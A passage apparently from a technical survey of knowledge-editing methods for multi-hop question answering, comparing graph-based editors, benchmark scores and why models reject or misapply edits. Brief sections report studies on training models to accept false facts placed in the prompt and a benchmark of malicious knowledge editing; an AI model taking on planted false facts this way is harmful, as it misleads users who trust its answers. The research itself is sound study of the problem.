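KEDKG's extraction model can also produce a reversed triple. For example, it turns "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" into both (*Misery*, author, Richard Dawkins) and (Richard Dawkins, notable work, *Misery*). The reversed triple helps with questions that start from Dawkins. But if the author changes again, the new edit replaces only the first triple, which has the same subject and relation. The deletion rule would keep the reversed triple because its subject is different, leaving *Misery* among Dawkins's works.

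KEDKG uses a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to split a question into subquestions all at once, with a placeholder for each bridge entity. For each subquestion, KEDKG extracts candidate entities, and a small classifier picks the most likely subject. If the graph contains that subject, a second classifier scores each of its relations, and KEDKG uses the highest-scoring one if its probability exceeds 0.5. If the subject is missing or no relation scores above 0.5, the base model answers from its weights.

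In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the question is on which continent the sport associated with Watford F.C. originated. The edits change association football's country of origin to Brazil and Brazil's continent to Africa. The graph contains nothing about Watford, so the base model supplies the first step, "association football". KEDKG then follows two stored edges, to Brazil and then to Africa.

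KEDKG's accuracy depends heavily on its trained classifiers. With Llama-2-7B and every edit in memory, its multi-hop accuracy was 48.3 per cent. This fell to 23.1 per cent when Lu and colleagues replaced the entity classifier with a general sentence-similarity model, and to 16.8 per cent when they replaced the relation classifier instead. GWalk works without trained classifiers, perhaps because it compares two short relation phrases, whereas KEDKG compares a whole subquestion with a relation name.

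When KEDKG stopped deleting older edits, its accuracy fell from 48.3 to 41.1 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting edits in MQuAKE. However, Zhong and colleagues found directly contradictory edits to only one fact in that set, the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, affecting three cases. The drop of about 7 points amounts to more than 200 cases, so most of the conflicts may have come from the triples KEDKG itself extracted.

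KEDKG's scores may also be too high, for the same reason as Reason-KE's. Lu and colleagues report no overlap between training and test cases, but they trained on MQuAKE's full counterfactual set and tested on the 3,000-case sample drawn from it.

### GMeLLo and RAE: adding unedited facts

A graph that holds only edits lacks the unedited facts that a multi-hop question may also need, so the language model has to supply them. Two editing methods avoid this by writing the edits into Wikidata. If one edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery* and another makes Birmingham the capital of the United Kingdom, the graph already contains the fact that links them, Dawkins's citizenship. The method can then follow the graph from *Misery* to Birmingham without querying the model for a fact.

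Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments*, introduced GMeLLo, which turns the whole question into one database query. Their example asks for the capital of the country of which the child of Eeyore's creator is a citizen. The language model extracts this chain:

Eeyore → creator → ?x → child → ?y → country of citizenship → ?z → capital → ?m

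A program inserts the entity and the relations into a template in SPARQL, a language for querying graphs, and the database returns ?m. GMeLLo also retrieves the edits most similar to the question and gives them to the language model, which produces a second answer. GMeLLo uses the language model's answer only if the graph query returns nothing.

The table shows how often each part was correct on MQuAKE's 3,000 counterfactual cases, in percentages.

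| Base model and edits in memory | Language model alone | Graph alone | GMeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 1 case | 71.0 | 43.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-J, 3,000 cases | 12.2 | 43.3 | 49.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, 1 case | 72.6 | 35.9 | 71.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 cases | 13.5 | 35.9 | 41.9 |

The language model could search the memory only with the whole question, so its accuracy collapsed when the memory was large. The graph's accuracy did not change, which suggests that the graph contained the same edits in every test.

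Giving the graph's answer priority helps only when the graph is right more often than the language model. With one case's edits in memory, Vicuna was right and the graph wrong on 21.8 per cent of individual questions, while the reverse held for 7.7 per cent. With 3,000 cases, those figures were 1.2 and 20.0 per cent. A bad query can follow real relations to the wrong entity instead of returning nothing, and GMeLLo then overrides Vicuna's answer even if it was correct.

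RAE, from Shi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-enhanced Knowledge Editing in Language Models for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, never writes a query or a subquestion. It starts at the entity named in the question and explores outward, keeping the best two paths at each hop. A language model, which can be as small as GPT-2, estimates how well each sequence of relations fits the question. The score depends on the ratio

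p(r₁, …, rₙ | q, s₁) / p(r₁, …, rₙ | s₁)

where q is the question, s₁ is the entity it names and r₁ to rₙ are the relations along the path. The top line is the probability of the relations given the question, and the bottom line is their probability without it. Dividing by the second keeps RAE from favouring relations that are common whatever the question asks.

RAE deliberately retrieves a longer chain of facts than the question needs, then trims it. It gives the model the first fact, then the first two, and so on, and keeps the set that leaves the model least uncertain about its next word. To test the trimming, Shi and colleagues always retrieved two facts too many. Trimming raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 63.0 to 73.3 per cent for GPT-2, and on four-hop questions from 61.6 to 65.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B-chat.

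With all the edits in place, RAE scored 69.1 per cent on the counterfactual cases with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 20.7 for MeLLo. A simpler search that follows the most probable relations scored 45.7, so the quality of the search matters as well as the graph.

RAE's advantage in retrieval appears only on longer chains. With Llama-2, MeLLo scored 80.0 per cent for retrieving the facts of two-hop chains and RAE scored 69.3. On four-hop chains, MeLLo scored 25.7 and RAE 47.0. Shi and colleagues also gave RAE some help in these tests by setting its search to four hops for two-hop questions, five for three-hop questions and six for four-hop questions, although they note that an editor can't know in advance how many hops a question needs.

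### CAPE-KG: separate layers

Overwriting Wikidata facts with edits erases the original facts. CAPE-KG, presented in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025), keeps unedited facts in a base layer and stores each test case's edits in a separate layer on top. An edit takes priority over the base fact with the same subject and relation, and removing the edit layer would restore the original fact.

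CAPE-KG splits the question and sends each subquestion to the edit layer if its subject or its relation appears in one of the case's edits. Other subquestions go to the base layer. The lookup then has several chances to succeed:

- It first tries the candidate entities that a classifier scores at 0.6 or more, leaving out any that score well below the rest.
- If no candidate reaches 0.6, a language model picks the most plausible one.
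- If CAPE-KG still has no valid entity, another classifier judges whether the subquestion concerns an edit. If so, the model answers with the edit in its prompt. If not, it answers alone.

The last step addresses a weakness in KEDKG and GWalk, which fall back on the model's old knowledge whenever a lookup fails, even if it failed only because a name was badly matched.

With Llama-2-7B, CAPE-KG scored 78.0 per cent with one case's edits in memory and 78.4 with every case's edits, while KEDKG fell from 66.8 to 48.3. But CAPE-KG searches only the current case's edits, so its stable score does not show that it can search a large memory. Deng and colleagues defend this isolation as suitable for different users or domains, using an example in which one edit changes K-pop's country of origin to Turkey and another changes it to Germany. Keeping these edits separate makes sense if they belong to different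 users, but if both are meant to correct one shared store, someone has to choose between them.

CAPE-KG's lead probably comes less from isolation than from its retrieval procedure. In tests whose full-system scores match those for GPT-3.5, removing the retrieval procedure lowered accuracy with all edits from 79.0 to 51.9 per cent. Removing the isolated updates lowered it to 74.3 per cent, and removing the layered graph lowered it to 75.7 per cent.

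| Editor | What the graph holds | How a question becomes a lookup | What happens if the lookup fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWalk | Edits | A subject and a list of relations, matched by embeddings | The model's own answer stands |
| KEDKG | Edits | Subquestions; classifiers pick an entity, then a relation | The base model answers |
| GMeLLo | Wikidata with the edits written in | One formal query for the whole chain | The model answers from edits similar to the question |
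| RAE | Wikidata with the edits written in | A guided walk from the entity in the question | No separate fallback; the model gets whatever facts the walk found |
| CAPE-KG | Unedited facts, with a layer of edits for each case | Subquestions, each sent to one layer | A language model picks an entity, or answers with any relevant edit in its prompt |

ALEX, from the previous section, gives its memory some structure without using a graph. It groups edits with similar meanings into clusters, so a search can find the right cluster first and then look only inside it. With 10,000 edits in 100 equal clusters, a search takes about 200 comparisons (100 to choose the cluster and 100 inside it) instead of 10,000. But the clusters don't record how facts are connected. The edit about Glasgow would probably be grouped with other edits about headquarters, and nothing would link it to James Watt.

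### Working out the consequences in advance

All the graph editors above follow the chain when a question arrives. RULE-KE and ChainEdit instead use logical rules to derive an edit's consequences when the edit arrives. RULE-KE can add the derived facts to a memory or pass them to a weight editor, while ChainEdit writes them into the model.

Take the rule that an organization is in the country where it has its headquarters:

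(x, headquarters, y) and (y, country, z) → (x, country, z)

The edit (University of Glasgow, headquarters, Glasgow → Beijing) matches the first condition and the background fact (Beijing, country, China) matches the second, so the rule produces the triple (University of Glasgow, country, China). If someone asks which country the university is in, even a gate that only recognizes paraphrases should find the answer. Without the derived triple, that question would take two hops.

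The number of derived facts can grow quickly. Suppose a second rule says that people work in the country where their employer is. If the graph lists 5,000 employees of the university, the single edit now produces 5,001 derived facts. More generally, if each fact leads to b others and the rules run for d rounds, the total is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

which is 1,110 for ten facts at each step and three rounds. Stopping after one round keeps the memory small but leaves longer chains uncovered.

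Derived facts can also become wrong. If a later edit moves Beijing to another country, the triple that puts the university in China has to change too, as do all 5,000 triples about its employees. The editor therefore needs a record of which edits and background facts produced each derived triple. Otherwise, an outdated triple will still match the question and supply a wrong answer. Walking the graph at question time avoids this problem because it uses the graph's current facts.

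Rules also have exceptions, and applying a rule to one stores a false fact as if it were a correction. For example, some people work in a different country from their employer's headquarters, and the rule that siblings share a mother fails for some half-siblings.

### Where graph lookups fail

A graph doesn't solve edit skipping. If the model turns the earlier question about the First Lady into a single relation, "First Lady", the node for the United States has no such arrow, and GWalk and KEDKG would use the model's old answer. GMeLLo reduces this risk by making the model choose relations for both edits and questions from the same list of 50. However, a relation that isn't on the list has to be replaced by the nearest one that is.

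The language model can also build the triple incorrectly. Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna often reversed subject and object, turning the edit about *Misery* into a statement that *Misery* was the author of Richard Dawkins. It also split "country of citizenship" into two relations, "citizenship" and "country". When an edit is a sentence in a prompt, the model can still interpret it despite small errors like these because it reads the sentence as a whole, but a graph query uses the name and direction of each relation exactly as stored.

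Some facts do not fit into triples. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a question about a Marvel actor whose first and last names begin with the same letter, and no ordinary graph has a relation for that. A plain triple for the British prime minister also has no place for the dates in office. Chen and colleagues leave questions about the past to future work.

The effort of keeping a graph current depends on what it holds. A graph of edits alone is small. The edits for 3,000 of the corrected MQuAKE cases come to 2,991 distinct facts. A graph that also contains unedited facts is far larger, and someone has to keep it consistent with the edits as both change. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that one shared graph could serve many language models, whereas a list of edits has to match what a particular model gets wrong.

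### Testing Wikidata editors on Wikidata questions

RAE and GMeLLo search Wikidata, the same graph that supplied MQuAKE's questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this may give such editors an advantage, but say this is unconfirmed.

RAE's benchmark scores may well overstate how accurately it would answer users' questions. Every unedited fact that a test question needs was in Wikidata when the benchmark's designers built the question, but a user's question could easily need a fact that Wikidata lacks. RAE's result with GPT-2 also suggests that its scores depend on the graph being complete. GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters and probably cannot recall many of the linking facts, yet RAE scored 62.8 per cent with it on the counterfactual cases, not far below the 69.1 per cent with Llama-2-7B-chat. The graph must be supplying most of the knowledge, as RAE is designed to have it do.

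GMeLLo had a more direct advantage because its 50 relations came from the test questions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 examine those questions and kept the relations that appeared most often. An editing system in ordinary use would have to choose its relations before seeing the questions.

GWalk does well on MQuAKE without storing Wikidata's unedited facts, so the overlap can't explain the success of graphs in general. How much the overlap helps RAE and GMeLLo is still unknown. Researchers could measure how far accuracy falls when they delete some of the unedited facts from the graph before the test, or when they write questions from a source other than Wikidata.

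## When the edit is retrieved and the model keeps its old answer

Retrieving the right edit does not ensure that the model will use it. By its designers' count, MeLLo answered 73.1 per cent of cases correctly when retrieval succeeded, and their other figures imply a lower rate. Some of the failures are reasoning errors or gaps in the model's background facts. In others, the edit is in the prompt and parametric knowledge decides the answer anyway. This can happen at three points:

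- The model compares the edit with its own answer, finds no contradiction and keeps its answer.
- The model states the new fact, then denies it.
- The model uses the new fact for one hop, then answers a later hop as if nothing had changed. It might name Sunak as Prime Minister and then give Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife.

A wrong final answer does not by itself show that the model used the old fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models Wikipedia passages and matching versions with invented people, places and dates. All nine did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question, but their wrong answers rarely matched the real-world ones. Unfamiliar facts can evidently make reasoning harder without causing the model to give a memorized answer.

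### A contradiction check that finds no conflict

MeLLo's model answers each subquestion before it sees the retrieved edit, which may favour the old answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 single-fact questions and supplied a sentence containing a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong film director. In one condition, the sentence came with the question. In another, the model had already answered, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the sentence.

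| Model | Sentence with the question | Sentence after the model's own answer | The same, for the best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |

DeepSeek V3 kept its old answer less often than the table suggests, because about a quarter of its replies in the second condition gave neither answer. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier, in the same message as the sentence, had almost no effect, and it still followed the sentence 98.2 per cent of the time. The rate dropped when the model's own answer appeared in the conversation, as it does in MeLLo's transcript.

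PokeMQA avoids this by skipping the tentative answer when its gate returns an edit. DecKER relies mostly on retrieval scores, rather than the language model, to decide whether to use an edit. It accepts an edit if the edit's retrieval score is above 1.5 and at least 0.1 above the runner-up's, and rejects it if both tests fail. If only one test passes, the model judges whether the original, unedited fact fits the current step. This question is easier because the model has no reason to doubt the original fact. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, accuracy suffered most when the model made every decision alone.

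### Stating the new fact and then denying it

In an example from the same paper, an edit attributes the First Folio to the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The model repeated the edit, wrote that it was incorrect, tried to correct it and never reached an answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often this happens, mainly with weight editors. They counted an edit as self-refuted if, in any response, the model asserted the new object, then explicitly negated it and did not return to it. They tested each edit with direct questions and with multiple-choice questions that offered the old and new answers and asked the model to describe the subject. With direct questions alone, edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B refuted between 4.1 and 29.3 per cent of the edits, depending on the editor. With both kinds of question, the highest rate was 47.3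 per cent.

To test whether weight damage was responsible, Li and colleagues forced unedited models to begin each response with a sentence giving the new answer. Qwen2.5-7B then refuted 95.6 per cent of the edits. The rate fell to 6.6 per cent when the prompt also contained a short invented news story explaining how the change came about.

Li and colleagues conclude that adding an isolated fact is a flawed way to edit a model. The 95.6 per cent figure is weak support for that, because the prompt gave the unedited model no sign that anything had changed, so it was right to correct the false sentence it had just produced. The 6.6 per cent figure is more relevant to memory-based editors, since the model received the story as text, much as it would receive a retrieved edit. But the story also included a statement that the new answer was true and the old one obsolete. Testing a prompt with that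 statement and no explanation would have shown how much the explanation contributed.

### A change of route after the edit

An edit can also disrupt steps that it should leave alone. The DecKER researchers took 300 counterfactual MQuAKE questions and ran several editors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with either the original facts or the edits in memory. (For MEMIT and EditCoT, the first score comes from the unedited model's written reasoning.) They also listed the relations the model used on the way to each answer and compared the two lists:

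similarity = Σᵢ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / max(n, m)

where r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the relations at step i before and after the edit, n and m are the numbers of steps, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two relations' embeddings. An edit replaces an entity but no relation, so the lists should match.

| Editor | Accuracy before the edit (%) | Accuracy after the edit (%) | Similarity of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
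| MEMIT | 61.0 | 3.7 | 0.29 |
| MeLLo | 55.0 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| PokeMQA | 69.7 | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| EditCoT | 61.0 | 25.0 | 0.61 |
| DecKER | 58.0 | 47.3 | 1.00 |

MeLLo's loss of nearly nine-tenths of its accuracy includes both edits that the search missed and edits that the model retrieved but rejected in favor of its parametric knowledge. The model can usually supply an original fact from its weights if the search misses it, but if the search misses an edit, the answer will be wrong.

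The similarity scores are better evidence that the edits changed the reasoning, but they exaggerate the change because one extra step at the start misaligns every later relation with its counterpart. DecKER gets a perfect score because the model writes the whole chain, with blanks for the entities, before it receives any edit, and the editor uses the same chain in both conditions. When an edit applies, DecKER copies the edit's object straight into the blank, so the model has no opportunity to override it.

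### Ignoring the context and following it too far

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies two-hop questions such as "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the learned fact that Paris is in France but still use the learned fact that the tower is in Paris.

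One study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on chains of causes and effects. In each prompt, the model had to assume that one event causes another, then answer a yes-or-no question about a cause and an effect one or two steps apart. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The study also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples.

| The assumption | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
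|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding; does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100 | 90–100 |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables; does it improve his health? | 60–75 | About 90 |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand; does it help cacti grow? | About 50 | Slightly better |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks; does heavy rain cause flooding? | High; GPT-5 nearly perfect | Better than GPT-4o without it |

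The collapse on contradictory assumptions is striking, but the questions leave room for disagreement. Someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still doubt that more rain is good for cacti. New fact triples have clearer consequences, and o4-mini did much better with them in tests by Feng and colleagues, though those facts were real.

Yamin and colleagues call the failure to use an assumption "context-ignoring" and the opposite error, following the prompt blindly, "context-overfitting". They produced context-overfitting in small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial graph of facts. Once a model could combine two stored facts, they fine-tuned it on questions that each included a changed fact. The changed fact affected the first hop in a third of the questions, affected the second hop in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

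The model soon learned to repeat the entity in the changed fact. This gives the right answer whenever the change affects the second hop, just as copying an edit gave MeLLo some of its correct answers. But the model never did well when the changed fact was irrelevant. Fine-tuning on a different task, writing out the steps between stored facts, reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the new format was not the obstacle. The model had learned to use the context but couldn't tell when it was relevant. Mixing the same kind of example into the original training brought accuracy close to 100 per cent on all three types of question, but someone editing an existing model can't change its original training.

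### Remedies that leave the base model alone

One remedy is to have a separate model answer the question, as SERAC does. On QA-hard, SERAC's answering model did far better than the base model given the same edits, but it may not be able to reason from those edits.

Showing the model examples in the prompt takes less compute. IKE's 32 examples teach the model to repeat a new fact, but none of them continues to a second hop. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing steps by giving the model examples that each contain a new fact, a multi-hop question, the reasoning and the answer. For instance, if the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, the reasoning goes from Kemper to Croatia and then to Croatia's head of state. The prompt normally contains the five examples whose questions are most similar to the one being asked.

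On counterfactual MQuAKE questions, RippleCOT scored 81.7 per cent with GPT-J and 87.3 per cent with Vicuna-7B. With only the new fact in the prompt and no examples, the models scored 67.2 and 20.6 per cent. Adding an instruction to think step by step lowered those scores to 59.3 and 20.0 per cent.

These results look too good to reflect better use of edits alone. Unedited GPT-J scored only 40.5 per cent on the original chains in Zhong and colleagues' tests. By default, RippleCOT takes its examples from MQuAKE, so unless Zhao and colleagues excluded related cases, an example could share an edit or even an answer with the test question. RippleCOT's accuracy with GPT-J also barely changed as the memory grew from one case's edits (80.1 per cent) to those for 3,000 cases (79.9 per cent). Zhao and colleagues credit the reasoning examples, but good reasoning cannot make up for an edit that the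 search fails to find.

Another easy approach is to have the model flag the conflict before it reasons. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on logic problems. Accuracy averaged 72 per cent when the content agreed with the models' prior knowledge and 58 per cent when it didn't, even though the prompt told them to reason only from the premises. Asking a model whether a statement was believable before asking what followed from it halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. IRAKE instead hides an edit's answer from the model so that no conflict arises. The two approaches suit different tasks, and a direct comparison on multi-hop edits would be easy to run.

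### Training the model to accept edits

CODE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains the change and its explanation into the weights. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher keeps the original weights and sees the invented news story, while the student sees only the question. Training has two stages:

1. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning. CODE selects the one that makes the new answer most probable and fine-tunes the student on it.
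2. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its prediction for each token toward the teacher's.

The second stage minimizes

L = E_y Σₜ KL(π_T(· | q, N, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎))

where q is the question, N is the news story, y is a response written by the student, and π_T and π_θ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Because the student practises on its own responses, it also learns what to do after the kind of sentence that used to lead to a denial.

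On two-hop counterfactual questions, CODE scored 67.0 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and 75.3 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, and the models refuted about 6 per cent of the edits. Without the story, Qwen's refutation rate rose to 54.4 per cent. This is better evidence for the value of explanations than the forced-answer test. But training took 569 seconds for a single edit, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90. Training also changes the weights, so deleting a stored sentence no longer undoes the correction.

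Training the model once to accept whatever the memory supplies would keep that advantage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They then tested the model with new false facts in the same part of the prompt. The share of responses that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

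The original model's 9 per cent does not mean that it usually rejected the fact. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source, which would be acceptable in a knowledge editor. The more relevant change was in the model's activations. Sutradhar and Roger decoded them into words and found that terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when the original model processed a false fact. After training, these terms appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. When challenged, the trained model still abandoned the fact more often than a model fine-tuned on that single fact. A model that accepts anything in the marked part of its prompt will also accept a correction that someone entered by mistake.

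### How much depends on the edits being false

Many counterfactual datasets replace an object with a random one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) points out that this can create implausible changes, such as moving something to a place where it could not be. If models keep their old answers because the edits are implausible, test scores underestimate how well editors would handle real corrections.

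Models are less likely to apply an edit that is implausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 24 false facts, ranging from a golfer's invented career decision to a new law of gravity. With a persuasive prompt for each fact, the model applied most of them to coding tasks and to estimates several steps removed, but it applied the blatantly false ones much less. It often abandoned the facts when another model argued against them. Each prompt was the most effective of 20 written for its fact, so a bare edit would probably do worse.

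Models are also more likely to adopt a new fact when the surrounding text supports it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models false facts, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the fact in question, here Poland's capital. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

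In the DecKER tests, with Llama-3.1-8B and all the edits in memory, MeLLo scored 11.0 per cent on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions and 57.7 per cent on its questions about real changes. The truth of the edits may not explain the whole gap, because each real-change case also needs just one edit, from a much smaller memory.

The models may also already know the real changes. Li and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 52.3 per cent of the two-hop real-change questions and 1.5 per cent of the counterfactual ones. The next table gives the percentage of edits that each edited model refuted in two-hop cases.

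| Editor | Llama, counterfactual | Llama, real | Qwen, counterfactual | Qwen, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA (fine-tuning) | 47.3 | 16.4 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 9.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 5.4 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 9.5 | 74.5 | 33.7 |
| CODE | 6.5 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

Denials were rarer for real changes in every pair, though AlphaEdit's rate on Qwen was only slightly lower. AlphaEdit also reduced Qwen's accuracy on the real-change questions from 60.8 to 44.3 per cent, so damage to the model is a likelier cause of these denials than the edits' implausibility. WISE is the only editor in the table with a gate. The measure includes only edits whose new object the model gave when asked directly, so WISE's denials are not missed edits.

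Real corrections may be harder to make because they often involve facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is in dispute, and that these properties predict resistance better than the fact's popularity does. Heads of government and company headquarters are facts of this kind. A fair test would compare true changes from after the model's training with false changes to the same relations, and require the same number of edits for both.

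### Whether stronger models resist more

Among the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). Some small models followed the prompt only because they had no memorized answer to give. Post-training made Qwen3 models less likely to give the memorized answer, by 12.7 points on average, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral models more likely to give it, by 20.9 points. The wording of the question could shift a single model's result by as much as 95 points, so a ranking of models by this tendency would depend heavily on the prompt.

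Results from 2026 suggest that stronger models are better at recognizing a false edit but usually follow it anyway, unless something in the prompt sets their own answer against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed nearly every false sentence when it came with the question. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn triples into text. Larger models were better at recognizing false triples, but quality ratings were only 0.05 points lower for false triples on a five-point scale. With a different model as judge, the effect was three to four times as large. On multi-hop questions, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that the gap between repeating an edit and reasoning from it was larger in smaller models.

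### A defect or a reasonable refusal

One can regard the model keeping its old answer as a defect of editing, because whoever maintains the memory has decided that the new fact is correct and the model is supposed to use it.

A bare sentence in a prompt gives the model little reason to abandon what it learned from many documents. The sentence could be a correction, a mistake or an attempt to plant false information, which developers want models to resist. On this view, a model that rejects the claim that Hendrik Lorentz wrote the First Folio is behaving sensibly, and the problem is that the prompt lacks instructions on how to treat the claim.

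The two explanations make different predictions. If the model keeps its old answer because the new claim is unsupported, clear instructions should solve the problem, and for single facts they do. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it in 6 to 12 per cent of cases, Llama in 51 per cent and DeepSeek in 71 per cent.

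Instructions are not enough for longer reasoning. Joishy and colleagues told their models to ignore factual correctness, and Yamin and colleagues told theirs to assume the premise, yet both found large drops in accuracy. Refusal is therefore a good explanation when a model rejects an edit outright, but not when it accepts the edit and then fails to work out what follows from it.

The instruction that worked best, to use only the supplied document, also can't be applied to a whole multi-hop question. The model could not recall where James Watt worked, and without that fact it would never reach the edit about Glasgow. An editor that splits the question can give the instruction only for subquestions where the gate returns an edit, so the model can still answer the others from its weights. But the instruction also makes the model more likely to follow a wrong edit if the gate returns one.

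## Edits applied where they do not belong, and why tests miss it

When the gate misses an edit, the user gets the model's old answer, which was already wrong, but when it applies an edit to a question the edit doesn't affect, it can replace a correct answer. Loosening the gate to catch more indirect questions therefore puts every question that no edit affects at risk, and these are the great majority in ordinary use.

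### Questions about the edited subject

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, measured how often SERAC makes this mistake. They stored 1,024 CounterFact edits and asked questions whose answers the edits should not change. CounterFact already had questions that swap the edited subject for a similar one. They added questions that keep the subject but change the relation. For an edit about who the American president is, such a question might be where the president lives. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

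| Editor | Similar subject | Same subject |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC trained with harder unrelated questions | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Retrieved edits placed in the prompt | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 97.0 | 95.9 |

SERAC changed its answer to two-thirds of the questions about the same subject. Chen and colleagues think its classifier had learned to treat the subject's name as a sign that the edit applies. They had trained it on ZsRE, whose unrelated questions look nothing like the edits, so it rarely needed a finer distinction to tell them apart. Checking the relation helps only partly. In one of Singh's tests, INLAY's relation check cut the false-fire rate from 97 to 67 per cent.

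EREN, the editor that Chen and colleagues propose, retrieves five edits and asks the base model to answer from them or reply "unanswerable". If the model gives that reply, it answers again without the edits. This protects unrelated answers well, but it is a strict test for multi-hop questions. The edit that makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* does not include where his employer has its headquarters, so a careful model could reply "unanswerable" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based, and then answer without the edit.

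Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their own multi-hop test, which used 512 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages. They stored all the passages as edits, so no linking fact was missing. As EREN retrieved more passages, its success rose from 38.9 to 70.7 per cent, while the share of answers to unrelated questions that it left unchanged fell from 95.7 to 89.1 per cent. EREN therefore lost about one point for every five it gained, whereas MeG lost three points for each point it gained on paraphrases. However, the unrelated questions were other HotpotQA questions, and the loss would probably have been larger on questions about the same subjects as the edits.

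### More hops, more chances to misfire

Decomposition makes each comparison easier but multiplies the number of decisions. If one hop in a four-hop chain has an edit, the gate has to open once and stay shut three times. Suppose it misfires on each unedited hop with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false fire over m unedited hops is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If the retrieval gate wrongly applies an edit on 5 per cent of unedited hops, a question with three such hops has a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrong edit, assuming the errors are independent. One is usually enough to make the final answer wrong.

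Wu and colleagues measured the harm from irrelevant edits by adding them to a memory that always held the edits a question needed. The table shows percentage accuracy on multi-hop questions with no irrelevant edits and with the largest number tested.

| Editor | Two hops: none | Two hops: most | Three hops: none | Three hops: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 80.9 | 65.8 | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| PokeMQA | 84.1 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
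| EditCoT | 76.4 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 16.9 |
| RAE | 88.9 | 85.3 | 71.1 | 58.1 |

Unlike MeLLo's retriever, which always returns an edit, PokeMQA's gate can return nothing. PokeMQA's score dropped far less than MeLLo's on two-hop questions but slightly more on three-hop questions. Edits retrieved when none applies may not account for the whole drop, since an irrelevant edit can also outrank the right one and cause it to be missed.

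### The audit of MQuAKE

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues audited MQuAKE for *MQuAKE-Remastered* and found its answer key unreliable for counting false fires. Many of MQuAKE's chains mix edited and unedited facts, which might otherwise make it a good benchmark for this purpose.

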